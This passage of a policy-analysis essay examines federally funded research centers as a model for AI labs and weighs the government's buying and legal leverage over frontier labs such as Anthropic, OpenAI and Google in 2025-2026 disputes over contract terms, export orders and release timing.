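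In return, AT&T gained an ally inside the government. This helped a good deal in the 1950s, when a few officials could settle the case in private. But the Pentagon could not bind the Justice Department, and the hints that Wilson received in 1949 did not end the suit. Google is the frontier lab in the most similar position, since the Justice Department has sued it for monopolization while the Pentagon buys its models. AT&T's experience suggests that defense work might win such a company some sympathy and perhaps a delay, if the officials who decide the case are willing to listen to the Pentagon.

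## Precedent: federally funded research centers

Sandia, which AT&T once ran without profit, is now the largest of 41 federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC is run privately, by a university, nonprofit or company, and works almost entirely for a government sponsor under special rules. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026) traces the model to the Second World War, when federal pay and hiring rules made it hard for the government to recruit scientists directly. A sponsor has far more say over a center's research than an ordinary customer has over a supplier's.

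### The bargain in the federal rule

Under Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an agency may set up a center only for a special long-term research need that neither its own staff nor existing contractors can meet as effectively. The center gets more access than contractors normally have to sensitive government data and other companies' proprietary data. In return, it must work objectively in the public interest, avoid organizational conflicts of interest and fully disclose its affairs to the sponsor.

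It is also barred from using this access to compete with private firms. Suppose a center advises the military on a new satellite and needs to see the designs of two rival manufacturers. Neither would show them to a company that might bid against it next year.

*35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* requires the agreement between a sponsor and its center to cover at least the center's mission, what happens to its assets and savings if the relationship ends, and whether it may work for anyone else. The agreement lasts up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five more at a time. Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center has stayed objective and kept costs down. The head of the agency then decides whether to renew it. *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the regulation, renumbers these provisions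 but keeps most of their substance.

### Budgets, staff limits and pay

The centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, and 98.4 percent of it was federal money, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. The examples below add up research spending, not total budgets, for each operator's centers, using the agency's *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers, by FFRDC*.

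| Operator | Centers | Sponsors | Research spending, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Honeywell subsidiary | Sandia National Laboratories | Energy Department | $4.67 billion |
| MITRE | Six, the largest for Pentagon systems engineering | Pentagon and civilian agencies | $2.29 billion |
| MIT | Lincoln Laboratory | Pentagon | $1.50 billion |
| Aerospace Corporation | One, for space systems | Pentagon | $1.39 billion |
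| RAND | Four, including Project Air Force | Pentagon and Homeland Security | $236 million |

Congress limits the growth of the Pentagon's ten centers. Gallo reports that it has barred the department from creating new ones every year since 1993. The House-passed defense spending bill for fiscal 2026 also rules out some obvious ways around the ban, such as having an existing operator open a second center. It limits spending on the centers' professional technical staff to about $2.89 billion, with no more than $461 million of that for centers that do studies and analysis, such as RAND's. Work funded through the intelligence budgets is exempt.

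These sums are small compared with a frontier lab's income. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would take in $2.89 billion in about 16 days. The limit covers staff, not computing, but a Pentagon center would still struggle to hire a team that could build a frontier model.

Pay is another obstacle. The bill bars the centers from using the money it provides to pay their board members, except for travel expenses and technical advice. A separate law limits how much of any contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse. The White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024) set that limit at $671,000 for 2025. Operators may pay more out of other income, and agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers. An AI center would probably need such an exception, because labs have offered some researchers many times the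 limit.

### How sponsors use their control

At Pentagon centers, the primary sponsor must approve all work before it goes on contract. The Energy Department keeps a field office at each of its centers to supervise daily operations. In 2013, three think tanks from different parts of the political spectrum jointly complained that officials were double-checking decisions that belonged to researchers and laboratory managers. They thought this micromanagement had destroyed much of the flexibility that justified using contractors.

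The department had reason to watch closely. In 2004, Los Alamos closed for seven months after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student, and the shutdown cost $370 million. But sponsors can control what a center works on and still know little about how well it performs. GAO found in 2022 that the office responsible for the Pentagon's FFRDC program had no annual access to information on the centers' performance and effectiveness.

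A sponsor that no longer needs a center can transfer it to another agency or phase it out. A small center serving the federal courts lost its status in January 2021. But such endings are rare, and many operators have run their centers for decades, including RAND, which has run Project Air Force since 1946.

The government can also keep a center and replace its operator. The Energy Department did this at Los Alamos in 2018 because of health and safety problems, though the University of California belonged to both the outgoing and the incoming management teams. In 2009, the department estimated that a competition took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. It also said most new contractors had not performed better overall than the old ones. The government can therefore credibly threaten to replace an operator after a serious failure, but doing so over an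 ordinary disagreement would be expensive.

The centers have few alternatives to their sponsor. RAND's Arroyo Center, which serves the Army, got all its federal research money from the Pentagon in fiscal 2025, and the Aerospace Corporation's center got about 85 percent, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*. The sponsor depends on the center too, because a replacement would lack its years of inside knowledge. Pentagon officials told GAO in 2018 that demand for the centers' services far exceeded what the annual staff limit allowed, so some work had to wait.

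The operator hires and manages the staff and is supposed to protect their objectivity. That protection covers researchers' conclusions, but the federal rule does not give a center a veto over how its sponsor uses the results, the kind of limit Anthropic wanted to keep.

### RAND and the Air Force

RAND's early work shows why a sponsor might value a research center's independence. In the early 1950s the Air Force asked RAND where to put bomber bases overseas. A team led by Albert Wohlstetter instead asked whether the bombers would survive a surprise attack, and concluded that many would not. The Air Force changed its plans after the team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases mainly for refueling.

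The Vietnam War tested the relationship more severely. In October 1969, six RAND analysts published a letter calling for the United States to withdraw from Vietnam. RAND's president, Henry Rowen, let them send it, although some colleagues feared RAND would lose contracts. One of the six, Daniel Ellsberg, was also secretly photocopying a classified Pentagon history of the war that RAND held in its safes. The New York Times began publishing the history, known as the Pentagon Papers, in June 1971.

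Defense Secretary Melvin Laird responded by having the Air Force take custody of the classified documents at RAND. Rowen resigned under pressure. The Air Force nonetheless kept RAND as the operator of its center.

The 1969 letter is better evidence than the leak of how the government treats unwelcome analysis, because the leak was a breach of security. In the letter, the analysts openly opposed government policy, and RAND kept its contract. The reaction to the leak does show that the government could apply pressure fastest through its control of classified documents. That control gave officials power over much of RAND's work without ending the agreement, since no other client could supply Air Force secrets.

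### MIT gives up one laboratory and keeps another

In 1969 students and some faculty at MIT protested the university's military research. Their main target was the Instrumentation Laboratory, next to the campus. It had designed the guidance system for the Apollo spacecraft and was working on guidance for the Poseidon, a submarine-launched nuclear missile. MIT also ran Lincoln Laboratory, which did radar and communications research at an Air Force base outside Cambridge.

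A university panel recommended that both laboratories do more civilian work. MIT struggled to fund that change at the Instrumentation Laboratory and announced in 1970 that it would give up the laboratory. In 1973 the laboratory became an independent nonprofit named after its founder, Charles Stark Draper. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, whose work was less directly tied to particular weapons and whose buildings were farther from the protesters.

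MIT made this choice broadly against its sponsors' interests, which shows that a parent institution has some power to decide which military work it houses. But the missile work continued at Draper, which later designed guidance for the Trident missile, so the protests affected MIT's role in the arms race much more than the arms race itself.

The military lost little when the laboratory left MIT because the laboratory kept its engineers, equipment and knowledge. A unit that adapts a frontier lab's models would also need its parent company to license it the weights, and even then it would fall behind as the parent trained better models. A lab that wanted to withdraw would therefore have more bargaining power than MIT had, and officials would have more reason to try to stop it.

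### What a frontier lab could accept

No frontier lab could become an FFRDC as a whole. The ban on using privileged access to compete with private firms would threaten its main business, and the sponsor would have to approve its research. A lab could more realistically run a center as an "identifiable separate operating unit", which the federal rule allows industrial companies to do. The ban on competing for federal contracts need not apply to the parent's other business, and the duty to disclose covers only the center's affairs.

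Companies already run some of these centers. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers* classifies four as industry-administered: Sandia, Los Alamos, Livermore and the Frederick cancer laboratory. Together they account for about 37 percent of research spending at all federally funded centers. The contractor Leidos, which also sells many other services to the government, runs Frederick through a subsidiary.

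A lab could probably accept a five-year agreement, staff with clearances, regular reviews and close supervision of one unit. Conflicts of interest would be harder to resolve. If OpenAI's unit tested Google's models for the Pentagon, or advised the Pentagon on which models to buy, Google would have good reason to object. Even if the unit were legally separate, OpenAI would still have an interest in the outcome.

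The unit could avoid that problem by working only on its parent's models, for example by adapting them for secret intelligence work. But then the Pentagon would struggle to show that existing contractors could not meet the need as effectively, since it already has agreements with eight companies for classified networks. Centers also may not engage in "quantity production or manufacturing" without legislation, and it is unclear whether running a model for millions of military users would count.

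Older disputes over federally funded research centers suggest that one for AI would be better used for work that involves conflicts of interest or companies' confidential information. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade association, argues that companies can now do systems engineering at least as well as the centers. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the Pentagon, agreed that for-profit firms could provide most of the technical services, but it still saw a need for centers in those two kinds of work.

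A federally funded nonprofit center could test unreleased frontier models from several labs without selling a competing one, and could pay evaluators more than the civil service does. It would give the government expertise of its own, so officials would rely less on the labs' accounts of their products. The labs might accept it more readily than a center run by a rival, although they would still have to trust it with their secrets. Its independence would also need protection from the agency sponsoring it, especially if that agency was buying the models and wanted good results.

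### Plans for AI in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has brought AI companies into existing centers. In November 2025 the president launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department to build an AI platform for science using the supercomputers and data of its national laboratories, 16 of which are FFRDCs. In December the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

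Also in December 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a $20 million investment in two AI centers with MITRE, one for manufacturing and the other for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE already operated NIST's cybersecurity FFRDC. The funding was enough for the new centers to study and apply AI, but too little to train models that could compete with the labs'.

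A House amendment proposed studying a far more ambitious project, a Pentagon-led effort to build artificial general intelligence. Congress would have to lift its yearly ban before the Pentagon could house that project in a new FFRDC. The Energy Department would be an easier sponsor because it does not face the ban and already has secure sites and large computers.

Under the Genesis agreements, the labs work with FFRDCs without taking on the duties of running one. They keep their commercial freedom, but a center's sponsor can still halt their work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages three of the centers, halted Anthropic's work in early 2026.

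## How much leverage the cases show

The National Nuclear Security Administration halted Anthropic's work in early 2026, but the company did not change its terms. An agency can hurt a lab by stopping a project, but it has leverage only if the lab makes a different decision because of that harm. The table shows whether this happened in the main cases since 2025 and in two older ones.

| Case | What officials wanted | What they could withhold or impose | What the company did | What each side paid |
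|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype agreements, July 2025 | Technical help, briefings and forecasts | Up to $200 million per lab | Four labs signed up for work they had sought | Pentagon: about $2 million committed per lab at signing. Labs: staff time |
| Anthropic's facility clearance | Vetting of the company and its managers | Access to secrets | Complied, and kept its usage policy | Both: 18 months of vetting |
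| "Any lawful use", Anthropic | An end to its last two limits | The contract, a designation, a government-wide ban | Refused | Anthropic: an expected $150 million or more a year. Pentagon: seven months replacing Claude |
| "Any lawful use", OpenAI | The same clause | The classified work | Accepted, with limits that mostly follow the law | OpenAI: a user boycott. Pentagon: OpenAI's control over its filters |
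| "Any lawful use", Google | The same clause | The classified work, with Anthropic's punishment as a warning | Accepted, and agreed to help adjust its filters | Google: a staff protest. Pentagon: no known concession of substance |
| Export order, June 2026 | No foreign access to two models | Civil and criminal penalties | Disabled both models for everyone, then made commitments | Anthropic: up to 18 days of sales. Agencies: two weeks without Mythos 5 |
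| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | A limited first release | Possibly a similar order | Agreed | OpenAI: a delay in sales. Government: little |
| Cryptography research | A pause, according to news reports | Nothing stated publicly | Reportedly paused | Anthropic: nearly two months of work, by one account. Defenders: perhaps later warnings |
| Detachment 201 | Advice from executives | The commissions | No known change in a company's decisions | Executives: a few weeks a year. Army: training and supervision |
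| Prime contractors, 2026 | More spending on factories, less on shareholders | Terms in future contracts | Four companies cut payouts by 36 percent | Shareholders: smaller payouts. Pentagon: little |
| AT&T, 1949 | A manager for Sandia | A pending antitrust suit | Ran the laboratory without profit | AT&T: its fee and some managers. Government: perhaps a milder settlement later |
| RAND, 1971 | Tighter control of secrets after a leak | Classified documents | Its president resigned | RAND: custody of the documents. Air Force: little |

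The amount of money offered does not predict which company gave way. Anthropic turned down a Pentagon contract in February 2026 and, less than four months later, obeyed an order that came with no money.

### What the money is worth to a lab

A contract worth up to $200 million over two years averages at most $100 million a year. That amount fell rapidly as a share of Anthropic's revenue. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the company's securities filing, gives revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025, $4.731 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $16.956 billion for the third quarter. The table multiplies the quarterly figures by four.

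| Company and period | Revenue at a yearly rate | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 2.2 percent |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $18.9 billion | 0.5 percent |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $67.8 billion | 0.15 percent |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | 0.2 percent |

The first-quarter figure matters most for the dispute, because Anthropic refused the clause in February. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate of roughly 1 percent, which appears to divide the whole two-year ceiling by a single year's revenue. All these shares are calculated as if the Pentagon would spend up to the ceiling. It committed about $2 million to Anthropic at signing, and by the third quarter of 2026 the company was taking in that much revenue every 16 minutes.

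OpenAI's figure is rougher because the company has not published comparable accounts. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. Fortune (2026) cautioned in August that OpenAI and Anthropic may not calculate their yearly rates the same way. Even if the estimate were off by half, the Pentagon's share would still be well under 1 percent. OpenAI's growth has reportedly stalled since the third quarter (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). That may make the company want government customers more, but $100 million a year would hardly change its finances.

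Anthropic sold to the defense sector through partners as well as through the prototype agreement. It expected to lose $150 million a year in Pentagon revenue, about 0.8 percent of its annualized first-quarter revenue. If defense contractors left too, $500 million would be at risk, or 2.6 percent. That loss would be noticeable but small for a company whose revenue more than doubled in the following quarter.

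Anthropic also has more money at stake when it enforces its rules against ordinary customers. It estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Over the first nine months of the year, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

Lockheed Martin, by contrast, made 63 percent of its 2025 sales to the Pentagon. To provide the same share of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the Pentagon would have to spend about $43 billion a year on Claude, more than twice what it committed under all its "other transaction" agreements in 2024. The prime contractors' smaller payouts in early 2026 suggest that the Pentagon's buying power can influence companies that depend on it this heavily, although the contractors had other reasons to save cash.

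### Buying power and legal power

A government has buying power when it can choose what to pay for and on what terms. It has legal power when it can order or forbid something and punish companies that disobey, whether or not they sell to the government. Anthropic faced mostly buying power until late February 2026, and both after that.

Buying power had some effect, since Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions while the Pentagon was bargaining only as a customer. But the company was already willing to support most military work, and a sale worth half a percent of its revenue was not enough to make it give up its last two limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company's position was that removing them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

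Threatening to use legal power does not always work either. On February 24, Hegseth also made legal threats, and Anthropic still refused. It had reason to think that much of what he threatened was unlawful, so it could refuse, sue and keep selling to everyone else.

Anthropic had no such room to refuse the export order. It took both models offline within hours, because the order affected its main business and ignoring it could have been a crime. Rejecting a contract term, by contrast, is legal, as even the government's supporters accept. The America First Policy Institute, which defended the designation, wrote that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business".

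The two disputes differed in their demands as well as their penalties, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the penalties. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off on Friday and back on later, but accepting the contract clause would have meant giving up its limits permanently. It might well have fought an export license that required it to support autonomous weapons. A company that obeys an order also hasn't necessarily changed its mind. The measures Anthropic agreed to afterward, such as a new classifier for a flaw it considered minor, are better evidence of leverage because they outlasted the order.

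Anthropic also told investors, in a prospectus seen by Reuters, that the government could take similar action again and that a change in officials' view of the company was itself a business risk (*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Officials may be able to influence the next launch without sending another letter. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that OpenAI might now hesitate to release a model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 ten days later.

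### The case that contracts matter more than their price

A contract's share of a lab's revenue leaves out much of its effect on the lab. A lab that works with the military hires people with clearances, assigns engineers to the work and promotes managers who value it. Its other customers may come to treat government approval as a sign of quality. After a few years, refusing a new term would mean breaking up a team and worrying those customers, which could cost the lab far more than the contract is worth.

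Anthropic fits this argument poorly, since it had been on classified networks longer than any other frontier lab and was the one that refused. Google fits better, because it built up its defense business after Project Maven and then accepted the "any lawful use" standard. But Anthropic's punishment also gave Google a reason not to refuse, so it is hard to tell how much the habit of defense work contributed to its decision.

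The government's contracts with other companies give it more power over a lab. Defense contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the government, or had used it to create them. Hegseth's boycott would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three later signed agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks.

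Large customers create a similar risk. Anthropic's five biggest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. If one of them had left to protect its own defense business, Anthropic could have lost more than ten times the Pentagon revenue it expected to lose in a year.

This part of the counterargument is persuasive, but it depends on legal power as well as contracts. The Pentagon can use its contracts to keep Claude out of its own work, but the wider boycott needed legal authority that Hegseth did not have. All three cloud companies were still selling Claude in the fall.

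Officials can sometimes benefit from such connections without ordering anything. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth during the dispute and declined to take Anthropic's side, according to a Semafor report cited by Mathews. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, but it also sells rival models and does a good deal of business with the military. Its researchers found the flaw that led to the export order. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies could become "quasi-regulators" of AI, because labs rely on a few such companies to train and sell their models. No public evidence shows that Amazon threatened to stop selling Claude, but Amazon could have harmed Anthropic much more than the Pentagon could by canceling its contract.

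### Why competition helps the buyer

Suppose three labs can each do the same military job, and all three would like to forbid the use of their models for mass surveillance. If they all insist, the Pentagon must accept the limit or go without. If one lab gives way, it wins the work, and the other two lose money without having prevented any surveillance. Each lab therefore has a reason to give way first, even if all three would prefer to hold firm together.

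OpenAI's agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline is close to this example, though OpenAI says it kept similar limits. OpenAI also requested equal terms for every lab, which would have made it harder for the government to play them off against one another. The labs could also form a coalition, as Emerson's theory suggests, but competitors that jointly refuse a customer's terms risk breaking antitrust law. A statute banning a particular use would solve the problem more cleanly, because no lab could then win business by permitting it.

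Competition protects the Pentagon only if it can switch suppliers. Replacing Claude took seven months, though the next replacement will probably be easier now that the Pentagon has more suppliers. If one lab pulls well ahead, the advantage could move back to it.

Foreign competition limits the government's legal power. An order that cuts off foreign customers gives them a reason to find a supplier that Washington cannot control. Linthicum made this point about the June order, though he thought Europe had no real alternative of its own. The Cairo Review expects such interventions to make Chinese open models more attractive, because anyone can download them and run them independently. Competition protects a lab only in the long run, however. Anthropic had to shut down its models on the evening of the order, and a bank in Frankfurt might need months to switch to a Chinese model.

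### Courts, staff and investors

Anthropic got its first injunction 17 days after it sued in March. At the same pace, a suit filed on the day of the export order would have produced a ruling on June 29, one day before the Commerce Department withdrew the controls. Courts can undo an unlawful penalty, but a lab may have already lost most of a model's launch by then. They may also let a penalty stand, as the D.C. Circuit did in September with the Pentagon's narrower exclusion. The prospect of losing in court probably deters officials most from penalties meant to last months or years.

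A lab that gives in risks losing employees. Anthropic had about 5,300 of them at the end of September 2026, and it warned investors that some might leave if they came to feel it was not living up to its safety mission. Skilled researchers can find another job far more easily than a lab can replace them. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief on Anthropic's side in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the D.C. Circuit case. Their employers signed with the Pentagon anyway, so staff pressure has limits.

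Investors disagreed about the refusal. Mathews spoke to six Anthropic investors. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the two limits but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints, and Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic: "Contracts lost but millions of supporters won." Two large investors, Lightspeed and Iconiq, meanwhile contacted others to look for a settlement.

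Those who wanted a settlement could not easily force one. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its board. When the company went public in November, its founders also received 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. The government would therefore struggle to change Anthropic's policy by frightening its shareholders, although a falling share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money. A lab with ordinary shareholder control would have less protection from this kind of pressure.

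### Favors outside defense contracts

Labs need more from the government than contracts. The Cairo Review lists support for chips, power, permits and access to foreign markets. The sums involved are far larger than any Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases as of its November filing, according to Sacra, much of it for computing. Of that total, $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. A government decision that delayed 1 percent of that year's spending would affect nearly $700 million, about seven times the average yearly value of the Pentagon agreement.

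Electricity and land are often the slowest things for a data center to obtain. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and make federal land available. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites for AI projects, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. In November it announced a $1 billion loan to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's electricity. Benefits like these usually go to a developer, a utility or a cloud company, and a lab gains from them as that company's customer.

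Export licenses for chips affect some labs more directly. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of advanced Nvidia chips to G42, an Emirati company that is building a data center complex for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. Without such approvals, the complex could not run on the best American hardware. In January 2026, Commerce began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. Amodei publicly attacked that policy the same month, even though Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon and needed official goodwill. But his objection also suited Anthropic's commercial interests, since the sales would help Chinese competitors.

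AI labs have requested more financial help from the government than they have received. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the administration to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. The next month, its chief financial officer suggested a federal "backstop" for the industry's borrowing, then withdrew the idea after criticism, and a White House adviser ruled out a bailout. The chipmaker Intel did receive federal money, in grants that the government converted into a stake of about 10 percent in August 2025. In June 2026, Trump expressed interest in similar stakes in leading AI labs, which would add partial ownership to the government's influence.

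No public record shows an official trading a permit, a chip license or a loan for a change in a lab's model or policies. Such a trade could leave few traces, since an executive who hopes for a license may agree to a request without anyone mentioning the license. When officials asked AT&T's president to run Sandia, he brought up the antitrust suit himself. The risk of such trades is greater where officials decide case by case than where a general rule applies. But the administration also wants American companies to build data centers quickly, so holding one up would work against its own goal.

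### Which lab decisions changed most

The evidence of government influence is clearest for release timing. Anthropic withdrew two models because of an order, and OpenAI said publicly that it had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both companies said they would have preferred to do otherwise. But both interruptions lasted only weeks, and neither shows that officials could keep a finished model off the market for long.

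The labs also changed which uses they permit. OpenAI and Google accepted the "any lawful use" terms that the Pentagon wanted in every AI contract, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions before refusing to drop the rest. These changes could last for years and may affect people's lives more than a late release. It is harder to show that the Pentagon caused them, because OpenAI had been loosening its rules on military work since 2024, and both OpenAI and Google wanted the business. The Pentagon also failed to change the limits that Anthropic defended most firmly.

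Officials got many security promises from the labs but clearly changed their minds less often. Labs accepted vetting, reporting and government testing, but they already favored much of this or needed it for other customers. The classifier that Anthropic built in June is the best example of a measure that a lab probably would not have taken at the time without pressure. The classifier made Anthropic's product slightly worse for ordinary programmers.

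Research topics rank lower because the main example, the reported pause in cryptography work, is unconfirmed. Anthropic's June promise of computing power for shared government priorities is better documented, but the company did not disclose the amount, so the commitment may have displaced very little other research. If a lengthy pause in cryptography work did happen, it would be a more serious intrusion than a delayed launch, because outsiders would never learn what the researchers might have found.

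The cases show the least evidence of government influence over how labs train their main models and the policies they use to judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic made special versions of Claude for national security customers, and OpenAI agreed to refine models for military missions, but neither is known to have changed its commercial model to suit the Pentagon. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase "minimal refusal rates". Google agreed to adjust safety settings on the government's system on request, which does not require it to train Gemini differently. Outsiders would have trouble detecting a change in training, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a change to a launch date.
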